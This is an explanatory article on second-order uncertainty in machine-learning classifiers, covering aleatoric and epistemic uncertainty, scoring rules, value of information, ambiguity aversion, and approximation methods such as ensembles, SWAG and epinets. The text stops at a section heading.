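# Second-order uncertainty in machine learning: separating uncertainty about labels from uncertainty about the model

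## What does a second-order prediction say that a probability does not?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers today output a probability for each label. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities, and methods that represent it indicate how well the training data support each forecast. The motive is that a forecast of 50% can arise in two ways. Inputs of that kind may carry one label half the time and another label the other half, so that nobody could do better than 50%. Or the training data may contain very little about inputs of that kind. Researchers call uncertainty from varying labels *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic*.

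Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a coin that has never been tossed, and so treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The forecaster started with the same belief about a second coin, but has since learned that it landed heads in 499 of 998 tosses. The forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins, so it doesn't show how much less the forecaster knows about the first. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a similar pair, a completely unknown coin and a coin that is certainly fair, and notes that averaging over the possible coins gives one half in both cases.

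Ignorance about the fresh coin affects the forecast once the question concerns two tosses. The probability of two heads in a row is about 0.250 for the worn coin and 1/3 for the fresh one. They differ because the first toss is evidence about the coin. If the fresh coin lands heads, a bias towards heads becomes more credible, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A head from the worn coin raises the probability only from 0.5 to 501/1001, or roughly 0.5005. If θ is the unknown chance of heads, the probability of two heads is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. This is 1/4 + 1/12 for the fresh coin and 1/4 + 0.00025 for the worn coin. A forecaster who kept only the probability 0.5 for each coin would give two heads a probability of 1/4 in both cases, which is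 much too low for the fresh coin.

### Distributions over distributions

A *first-order prediction* is a single probability distribution over the possible labels of an input. With K labels, it is a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It is therefore one point in the probability simplex, the set of all such lists. The simplex is a line segment for two labels and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one label, and the center gives each label probability 1/3.

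A *second-order prediction* spreads probability over the whole simplex, giving each point a weight according to how plausible it is as the true label distribution. The usual symbol is Q. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, arrange predictions as a ladder of increasing awareness of uncertainty, from a bare label to a probability for each label to a distribution over such probabilities. When Q puts all its weight on one point, the top rung collapses into the one below, and Sale and colleagues treat that case as the absence of epistemic uncertainty. (Some methods drop the weights and keep only a set of plausible points, called a credal set.)

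For two labels, the standard choice of Q is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b), and for a given mean it narrows as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat and describes the fresh coin. Beta(500, 500) is concentrated around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and describes the worn coin. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to any number of labels, with one parameter αₖ per label and a mean of αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters. If a photograph might show a cat, a dog or a fox, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) and Dirichlet(200, 200, 200) both give each animal a mean probability of one third. The large parameters suit a blurry picture on which hundreds of human labellers have split evenly, and the small ones suit a picture about which there is no information.

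The Beta parameters of the worn coin come from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight for each candidate model h, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability that h gives to the observed data D. The result, rescaled to sum to 1, is the *posterior*: p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h). When the candidates are coins, each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(500, 500) after 499 heads and 499 tails. When the candidates are classifiers, each one turns an input x into a first-order prediction, and the posterior weights on the classifiers become weights on points of the simplex. Those weights are Q at x. Averaging the points with these weights gives an ordinary probability forecast, θ̄, which is the same for both coins.

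### Putting sizes on the two kinds of uncertainty

Measuring either uncertainty requires a loss, which scores a forecast against what happened. One example is the Brier score, which adds up, over the labels, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the label that occurred, 0 for the others). If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, forecasting heads with probability 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.42. Forecasting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.50, and no forecast gives less than 0.42. A loss whose average is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities is called a *proper scoring rule*. Many natural-looking losses are not proper. For example, if the loss is one minus the probability assigned to the label that occurred, forecasting 0.7 for this coin gives an average loss of 0.42, while forecasting 100% heads gives only 0.30, so the loss rewards exaggeration.

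The 0.42 is the *Bayes risk* of the coin under the Brier score, the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve, even knowing the true probabilities. The extra 0.08 in the expected loss of the forecaster who announced 0.9 is the *regret*, which some papers, including *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), call excess risk. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines the total risk at an input as the sum of these two terms, and identifies the Bayes risk with aleatoric uncertainty and the regret with epistemic uncertainty. More tosses can reduce the regret towards zero but don't change the Bayes risk. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds that where neither a better model nor a clearer question lowers the risk, the only way to avoid it is to decline to predict.

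These definitions refer to the true probabilities, which a learner does not have. A second-order prediction supplies a substitute, since the learner can average over Q, as though the truth were a random draw from its own beliefs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, state the three quantities that result:

- *Total uncertainty* is the expected loss of the averaged forecast θ̄ when the true distribution θ comes from Q.
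- *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the expected loss that would remain if somebody revealed θ before the learner had to predict.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is the difference, which is the improvement the learner can expect from being told θ.

The most common version uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual label. Under this loss, the Bayes risk is the Shannon *entropy*, H(θ) = −Σ θₖ log₂ θₖ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has 0. Total uncertainty is then the entropy of the averaged forecast, H(θ̄), and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of H(θ) over Q. The difference between them is the *mutual information* between the label and θ, the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty. The values for the two coins are as follows.

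| | Fresh coin, Beta(1, 1) | Worn coin, Beta(500, 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of two heads in a row | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | 0.721 | 0.9993 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | 0.279 | 0.0007 |

When nothing is known about a coin, most of its uncertainty is classed as aleatoric, but the figure of 0.721 is the average noisiness of all the coins it could be. The actual coin might have two heads and no noise. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in lecture slides for a summer school on imprecise probabilities, give the example of a sequence that begins 116, 304, 194, 341, 224. It looks random, but each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971, so the next number involves no chance. Somebody who has not spotted the rule will estimate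 a good deal of noise where there is none. Chau and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot measure aleatoric uncertainty precisely until its epistemic uncertainty has gone.

### Where the terms come from, and what they were meant to do

Paplhám and colleagues trace the terms *aleatory* and *epistemic* to risk analysis and reliability engineering, citing Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). Safety studies in the 1990s already separated the two kinds of uncertainty. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how this was done for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. Analysts treated possible disruptions to the site over 10,000 years as chance events, and their lack of precise knowledge about many of the model's inputs as subjective uncertainty. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and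 Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a pragmatic definition, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it through more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on the modeller, a point that critics of the split have since built on.

Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014) brought the distinction into machine learning in *Reliable Classification*, with medicine in mind. A doctor who realises that the doubt about a diagnosis comes from not knowing the disease well can look it up or ask a colleague before deciding, and Senge and colleagues wanted classifiers to give their users the same kind of warning. Instead of entropy, they computed a plausibility for each of two classes, which is high when some model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one gives that class a high probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which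 both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. The fresh coin scores 1 for epistemic and 0 for aleatoric uncertainty, and the worn coin scores about 0.07 and 0.93. The mutual information in the table above is also far higher for the fresh coin, but the sizes are very different, so values from the two measures are not directly comparable.

The first check was a simulation of repeated coin tosses. At the start, almost all the uncertainty was epistemic. The epistemic part fell toward zero as tosses accumulated, more slowly for coins close to fair, while the aleatoric part settled at a level that depended on the coin's bias. For an exactly fair coin, total uncertainty never fell, because knowing that a coin is fair does not help predict the next toss.

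Senge and colleagues then compared two classifiers on records of 1,199 patients who had gone to a general practitioner with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. Five yes-or-no attributes described each patient, giving 32 possible kinds of patient. One classifier was a table of disease frequencies for the 32 kinds, and the other was logistic regression, which assumes that each attribute contributes independently. As the training set grew, epistemic uncertainty fell for both, while aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly and then stayed near 0.1. The table, which assumes less and so has more to learn, showed much more epistemic uncertainty throughout. Its epistemic uncertainty was also higher for rarer kinds of patient, with a rank correlation of −0.91 between uncertainty and group size. The correlation was −0.15 for logistic regression, which can also learn about each kind from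 similar patients. The definitions would lead one to expect these patterns. But this problem is small enough to check the answer by counting patients, which is not possible with photographs.

Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the terms into deep learning in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They worked with neural networks that label every pixel of an image or estimate its depth. They described aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model that enough data would remove. On street scenes, their aleatoric estimate rose along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera, while their epistemic estimate rose on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one scene the network failed to pick out the footpath, and only the epistemic estimate rose there. They concluded that with the very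 large datasets common in computer vision, most epistemic uncertainty is already gone, so modelling aleatoric uncertainty does more for accuracy. But aleatoric uncertainty alone is not enough to identify an input unlike anything in the training data.

When an ordinary classifier outputs 50%, its user cannot tell whether the labels for that input really vary or the model has not learned that input. A second-order prediction is mainly supposed to let the user tell these cases apart, at least in principle, and so judge whether collecting more labelled examples would sharpen the forecast. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whose survey did most to make the distinction widely known in the field, borrow a weather example from Kull and Flach: one forecaster is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another gives a best estimate of 20% but has little data. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty by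 asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Both answers seem equally likely to someone who does not speak the language, and a dictionary removes the uncertainty (it means head).

Hüllermeier and Waegeman also accept that an agent that must answer immediately, and cannot wait or learn more, may have no use for knowing where its uncertainty comes from. Bayesians often make this point. The distinction starts to matter when the agent can decline to answer, delay, or look something up.

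## When does the second layer change a decision?

The Bayesian point about agents that must answer immediately has a short proof. Let L(a, k) be the loss from taking action a when the label turns out to be k. If the true label distribution is θ, the expected loss of a is Σₖ θₖ L(a, k). An agent that does not know θ averages this over its second-order distribution Q:

E_Q[Σₖ θₖ L(a, k)] = Σₖ E_Q[θₖ] L(a, k) = Σₖ θ̄ₖ L(a, k)

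An action's expected loss depends on the second-order prediction Q only through the average forecast θ̄. If two second-order predictions have the same average, each action has the same expected loss under both, so the same action is best.

The fresh coin and the worn coin both have an average heads probability of 0.5, so a bet that pays 3 units on heads and costs 2 on tails is worth half a unit on either. Even a bettor who is cautious about losing money has no reason to prefer one coin, since the chances of gaining 3 or losing 2 are equal with both. According to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), even models that keep second-order beliefs internally usually average them into a single distribution when making a decision.

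The proof works because expected loss is linear in θ, and it can fail for other criteria. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) calls behaviour that a single averaged model can reproduce *ambiguity neutrality*, and notes that the reduction generally fails when the criterion is not affine, meaning that its value for a mixture of coins is not the average of its values for each coin. Variance is an example. If the bettor wins or loses 1 unit on a coin with chance θ of heads, the variance of the result is 4θ(1−θ). Averaged over Q, this is 2/3 for the fresh coin and 0.999 for the worn one, although the averaged forecast gives a variance of 1 for both. Somebody who used the average of the variances would think the fresh coin the safer bet, even though less is known about it.

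### Paying for a look first

Now the bettor can choose heads or tails after seeing one toss, staking 1 unit at even odds. Without the toss, the bet is worth 0 on either coin. After seeing it, the bettor bets on the side that came up. On the fresh coin, that side has a probability of 2/3 next time, so the bet is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. On the worn coin, the probability is 501/1001, so the bet is worth 1/1001. Seeing one toss is therefore worth a third of a unit for the fresh coin and almost nothing for the worn one. Both coins have the same average θ, but the bettor's choice now depends on the toss, so the expected gain is an average of maximums and is no longer linear in θ.

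*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) attributes the general form of this calculation to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Lindley (1972). An experiment's value is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss of the best action taken afterwards. An extra observation does not always add value. A second toss of the fresh coin adds none, because it either confirms the first or makes the bettor indifferent again. A third toss raises the total value to 0.4. Knowing the coin's bias exactly would be worth 0.5, compared with only about 0.025 for the worn coin.

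Learning more about θ is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. At even odds, a bettor should call heads whatever the exact chance, so learning it is worth nothing. But if a correct call of heads paid 1 and a wrong one cost 3, the break-even chance would be 0.75, in the middle of the range, so learning more could change the bet and would be worth something. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. The epistemic measure derived from this loss is zero whenever all the plausible distributions agree on the most likely label, however much they differ otherwise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) bases its proposed replacement for the aleatoric-epistemic split on how the value of reducing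 uncertainty depends on the decision.

### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

A *marginal* prediction gives the probability of one label at one input. A *joint predictive distribution* gives the probability of every combination of labels at several inputs, and it can differ between models whose marginal predictions agree, as it did for two tosses of the two coins. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue that many decisions need the joint version. They imagine a website that recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user belongs to one of two types, each equally likely. The chances of enjoying each film are:

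| | First type of user | Second type of user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Film 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Film 3 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Film 4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

If the site goes by the averages, it recommends films 3 and 4, and about 13% of users dislike both. If it recommends films 1 and 2 instead, nearly every user enjoys one of them. Separate second-order predictions for each film would not reveal this, because they would describe films 1 and 2 identically, as equally likely to be certain to please or certain to disappoint. The site also has to know that a single unknown, the user's type, determines both outcomes.

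Wen and colleagues give a second example, a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. All but one of the options are known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. Every option therefore has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent with perfect marginal predictions can't tell which one is worth trying, and it needs a number of rounds proportional to K to find out. An agent with joint predictions tries the last option first and keeps picking it if the reward is 1, or switches to another if it is 0. After that first round, its average reward is 0.75 per round.

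They also prove a guarantee for a version of *Thompson sampling*, a method in which the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and picks the option that would be best there. If the agent can predict τ outcomes of every option jointly with an error of at most ε, the total reward it loses over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most

√(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T

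The first term is the bound for Thompson sampling with exact beliefs and becomes negligible per round as T grows. The other two grow in proportion to T, and the agent can reduce them only by predicting further ahead and more accurately. The agent doesn't need an explicit Q for this, only the ability to simulate outcomes from its joint predictions.

Joint predictions matter even for an agent that only has to forecast the next label, if it learns from a stream of data without storing the data. Wen and colleagues prove that such an agent must retain nearly all the information that the past data carried about future labels jointly. An agent that stored only "0.5" for a coin could not work out how far to move its forecast after the next head.

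Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, measured how much this matters for neural networks. They generated random two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, using randomly initialised networks to set the true label probabilities, and trained several kinds of model on between 1 and 1,000 examples. They then compared each model's predictions with the true probabilities, first for one label at a time and then for ten labels jointly. The measure was Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Some of the results were:

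| Model | Error, one label | Error, ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble (several networks trained from different random starts) | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with a fixed random function added to each network | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling (a slow approximation to the exact posterior) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

All four classified about 79% of test inputs correctly and had similar marginal error, but the joint error of the last two was 26% and 31% lower than the single network's. The ordinary deep ensemble, one of the most popular ways of getting a second layer, was hardly better than the single network.

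Osband and colleagues then tested the models on bandit problems with 1,000 options, using each model as the beliefs of a Thompson-sampling agent. They left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. After 50,000 rounds, an agent's lost reward correlated strongly with its model's joint error on the earlier test, but not significantly with the model's marginal error. This is evidence against Wang, Sun and Grosse's conclusion, drawn from regression problems, that joint scores add little in practice to marginal ones. The bandit problems were artificial, though, and the networks that generated them had the same form as the models. Changing the generating networks' width or activation function left both the joint errors and the bandit results highly correlated with the original ones.

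### Choosers who dislike unknown odds

So far the chooser has averaged over Q, but many people do not behave as if they do this. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe Daniel Ellsberg's classic example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but they also prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse. No second-order distribution over the contents of the urn can explain both choices, because averaging it still gives each colour a single probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, maintained that many reasonable people choose like this, deliberately and consistently. They like to know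 the odds, and both of the preferred bets have known odds, 1/3 and 2/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule in 1989. The chooser holds a set C of probability distributions (a credal set, in machine-learning terms), works out the expected utility of each option under every member of C, and ranks options by the lowest figure:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If C contains every possible mix of black and yellow, and utility is money, red is worth $33 and black $0. "Black or yellow" is worth $67, and "red or yellow" $33, because there might be no yellow balls. The rule, known as *maxmin expected utility*, yields both of the typical choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that it follows from a short list of conditions on preferences. The distinctive condition is that someone who is indifferent between two options never considers a mixture of them worse than either. For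 example, mixing a bet on black with a bet on yellow in equal parts gives a known 1/3 chance of winning.

Bayesians object that the rule goes wrong once the chooser can learn something. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, work through several cases, which can be adapted to this urn. Suppose a chooser has bet on "black or yellow", and somebody offers to say whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, to let the chooser swap black for red. On hearing "not yellow", the chooser updates every distribution in C. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the chooser swaps and ends up with the "red or yellow" bet, which looked worth only $33 at the start. A chooser who foresees this will refuse the free information, and would even pay up to $33 to avoid it. One who doesn't foresee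 it may pay a fee for the "black or yellow" bet and end up with "red or yellow" minus the fee, when "red or yellow" was available for nothing. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid information, because it can always ignore the information.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the refusal is a reasonable trade. The information has positive value even to this chooser, but hearing it also removes a commitment to the original plan, and here the commitment is worth more. He argues that a theory can keep only two of three properties: full freedom in attitudes to unknown odds, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that the chooser still wants to carry out later. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that paying for a worse bet is irrational. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's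 Axioms?*, criticize the Bayesian alternative. In their example, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, in unknown numbers. They argue that making up probabilities and acting as if they were known is not rational either, and that a worst-case rule is a defensible compromise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

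Much of this dispute is about where Q comes from. The weights for the worn coin rest on 998 tosses, so a rule that discarded them would waste evidence. If the weights are arbitrary, the worst-case rule is more attractive, but it can lead to perverse choices about whether to gather data, which is the main decision a second layer is meant to inform. A designer can avoid some of these bad choices by committing the system to a whole plan in advance, a commitment Siniscalchi's chooser lacks.

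### Abstaining, collecting labels, exploring and referring

A classifier that may abstain for a fixed loss does not need the second layer. Abstaining is one more action with a known loss, so the two-line proof still applies. The classifier should abstain whenever its best answer has a higher expected loss under θ̄ than abstaining does, and this rule treats both coins the same way. The second layer matters only if the aim is to abstain where a better-informed predictor would have done better, as in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), which bases the decision on expected regret.

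Deciding which labels to collect requires the second layer, because the learner gains nothing from labeling an input it already knows is a 50-50 case. Labels are usually collected to improve predictions on other inputs, so the learner also needs the joint distribution over the labels of different inputs to tell how far a label for one would shift the prediction for another. Exploration needs the same information, as the bandit examples show.

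The second layer can affect whether to refer a case to a human, depending on the expert. If the expert charges a fixed fee and has the same error rate on every case, referral works like abstention and the average forecast is enough. If the expert instead knows each coin's bias, consulting them before an even-odds bet is worth 0.5 on the fresh coin and 0.025 on the worn one. A fee of 0.1 is then worth paying only for the fresh coin, but a forecast of 0.5 for both coins isn't enough to decide which one to refer.

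What to tell an expert depends on what the expert already knows. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) shows that a set of likely labels adds nothing for a decision maker who already knows the joint distribution of features and outcomes. Experts rarely know that distribution, and they often have evidence the model lacks. If the model forecasts 0.5 and the expert has seen one extra head, the expert should raise the forecast a good deal for the fresh coin but hardly at all for the worn one.

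## How do models produce a second-order prediction?

For a coin, Bayes' rule gives the second-order distribution from the counts of heads and tails. A neural network computes label probabilities from weights, often millions of them. An exact posterior would require averaging over every possible setting of those weights, so researchers approximate it. Most methods collect predictions from many versions of a network and use the collection as Q, but some need only a single network.

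### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed what is probably the simplest method. It trains several copies of a network on the whole dataset, with a proper scoring rule as the loss. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble then averages the copies' outputs with equal weights. The paper recommends using five copies.

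Suppose five such networks sort photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and give these (invented) outputs for one picture:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Network 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Network 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Q for this picture puts weight 1/5 on each of five points in the triangle of label distributions. If all five networks had output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average forecast would be the same, but Q would put all its weight on a single point. The five rows also give joint probabilities for the labels of different pictures. If each network gives a second picture the same output as the first, the probability that both labels are "cat" is the average of the squared cat probabilities, 0.278, rather than the square of their average, 0.25.

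The networks in an ensemble differ because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Ideally, their predictions agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, but training does not force them to differ. That may be why the plain ensemble did little better than a single network on joint predictions in the Neural Testbed. The version that did better adds a fixed random function to each network, which training cancels near the data but not elsewhere.

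A bootstrap ensemble also varies the data. For each network, it draws N examples with replacement from the N available, to imitate collecting a new dataset each time. Each example has a 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N chance of being drawn at least once, so for large N each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse, and most deep ensembles since have trained every network on the full dataset. Disagreement among those networks therefore leaves out the variation that a different training set would have caused.

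The equal weights are chosen by convention rather than derived from Bayes' rule. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider this an advantage because Bayesian averaging gradually settles on the single best model in its class, which is a poor aim if the truth lies outside the class. An ensemble instead combines its members into a more flexible model. Chau and colleagues mention a more Bayesian reading, in which, under a suitable prior, the trained networks resemble samples from separate peaks of the posterior. But ordinary ensemble training is not by itself posterior inference.

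### Sampling the weights of one network

Bayesian methods approximate the posterior over the weights w with a distribution q, draw several settings of w from q, and run the input through the network once for each draw. The outputs form Q, as the five rows above did. The methods differ in how they find q.

*Variational inference* fits q during training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a well-known version, Bayes by Backprop, in which every weight has a mean and a spread in place of a single value. At each step, the algorithm draws weights from q, measures the loss, and adjusts the means and spreads to reduce

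E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term is small when the drawn weights fit the data D. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior. Their sum equals the divergence of q from the true posterior minus log p(D). Since log p(D) does not depend on q, minimising the objective brings q as close to the posterior as the form of q allows.

That form is restrictive. *BBQ-Networks* (2016), which applies the method to exploration in dialogue systems, uses the common independent Gaussian for each weight. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights but barely constrain how it divides between them, so that their true correlation is −0.99. The best independent Gaussians then have about a seventh of the true spread, and the network appears too certain on inputs where its prediction depends on how the sum divides. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*,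 Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) add that variational methods are difficult to train on large architectures.

The *Laplace approximation* comes after ordinary training, and software such as *laplax* (2025) applies it to existing networks. It measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values, then uses a Gaussian over the weights that is narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it worsens slowly. For the worn coin, it gives a standard deviation of 0.0158, which matches the exact posterior to three figures. It fails for the fresh coin, because a flat distribution has no curvature and the Gaussian would be infinitely wide. The full covariance matrix of ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, so in practice people keep only its diagonal or a compressed block for each layer.

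SWAG, the method of Maddox and colleagues, builds its Gaussian q from the weights that training visits. After ordinary training, stochastic gradient descent (the usual procedure of small weight updates on batches of examples) continues with a high, constant step size, so the weights keep moving among good solutions. The algorithm records the running mean of the weights, the running mean of their squares, and their deviations from the mean over the last K epochs (passes through the data). The mean becomes the centre of q. The covariance is half the sum of a diagonal part, based on the squares, and a part built from the K deviations, which captures the main directions in which weights moved together. The method assumes that the spread of the visited weights reflects the shape of the posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory behind this assumption does not hold for deep networks,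 but that the posterior was still roughly Gaussian in the directions that training explored, with a shape that SWAG matched well.

Laplace and SWAG describe the surroundings of one solution, while separately trained networks can end up at very different ones.

*Monte Carlo dropout* often requires no change to training, because many networks already train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step to prevent overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) keep dropout on at prediction time, run the input through the network T times, and treat the T outputs as samples from Q. They prove that dropout training approximately fits the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places probabilities directly on functions. In one test, they trained networks on past carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa and used them to predict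 a value far outside the period the readings covered. Standard dropout confidently predicted a senseless value, while Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was also senseless but had a wide spread around it.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout and think it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. A posterior has to depend on the data, but practitioners often fix the dropout rate in advance. At a rate of 0.5, a unit drops out half the time whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million.

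### One network, one pass

Evidential networks output the parameters of Q directly. In the classifier that Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018, the last layer produces a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each label instead of probabilities, and adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Evidence of (4, 2, 1) for cat, dog and fox gives Dirichlet(5, 3, 2), which has the same mean forecast as the five networks above. Its standard deviation for the cat probability, 0.15, is also close to their 0.17. Evidence of (49, 29, 19) gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.05, and no evidence gives the flat Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). A Dirichlet can't have two separate clusters inside the triangle, so it can't show that four networks lean towards cat or fox while one strongly prefers dog. The method also relies on the disputed assumption that a network can learn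 the right amount of evidence from ordinary labels.

Other single-pass methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. They address a weakness that Gal and Ghahramani sketch, in which a network's raw scores keep growing as an input moves away from the data, so a point far from every example can receive a probability near 1. These methods measure distance using the network's *features*, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes, because distance in the raw pixels means little.

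SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In networks whose layers add small corrections to their input, this keeps very different inputs from being mapped to the same features. SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a variance for each label's score. The variance grows with distance from the training features. Drawing scores from these Gaussians and converting them to probabilities gives Q.

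Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, uses similar limits but keeps the ordinary last layer. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats low density at a new input as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the ordinary output as aleatoric uncertainty. DDU has no Q, so it can flag a picture as unfamiliar but doesn't indicate which other label probabilities are plausible. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the limits on stretching do little for calibration or for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

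### Epinets and error predictors

An *epistemic neural network*, an idea from Osband and colleagues, takes a random number or vector z as a second input. Each value of z gives one complete classifier, and Q is the distribution of outputs as z varies. A deep ensemble is one example, where z is the index of the network. An *epinet* is a version that needs less compute. It is a small network that takes z and the features of a large network as inputs and adds a correction to the large network's scores. Part of the epinet is random and never trained, for the same reason as the fixed random functions in the improved ensemble. Each training step draws several values of z and lowers the loss averaged over them. To make joint predictions, which the film website in the earlier example needed, the user holds z fixed across inputs. This approach assumes that variation in the small network can stand in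 for variation in the whole model.

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), from Lahlou and colleagues, estimates regret without producing Q. It trains a classifier, records its losses on held-out examples, and trains a second model to predict the loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the Bayes risk from the predicted loss gives the estimated regret. For the earlier forecast of 0.9 on a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the average Brier score is 0.50 and the Bayes risk is 0.42, so the regret is 0.08. DEUP can detect errors that all members of an ensemble share, which their disagreement doesn't reveal. But it needs a way to estimate the Bayes risk, such as repeated labels for the same input, and the held-out examples must resemble the inputs the classifier will be used on.

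The costs relative to one ordinary network vary widely:

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of M networks | M full trainings | M passes |
| Variational inference | One slower training, twice the parameters | T passes |
| Laplace approximation | One training, then a curvature calculation | T passes |
| SWAG | One training plus extra epochs; storage for K + 2 copies of the weights | T passes |
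| Monte Carlo dropout | One training with dropout | T passes |
| Evidential network | One training with a special loss | One pass |
| SNGP, DDU | One training with limits on each layer, then a fit to the features | One pass |
| Epinet | One training plus a small network | One pass, then T passes of the small network |
| DEUP | One training plus a second model | One pass of each |

### Returning a set

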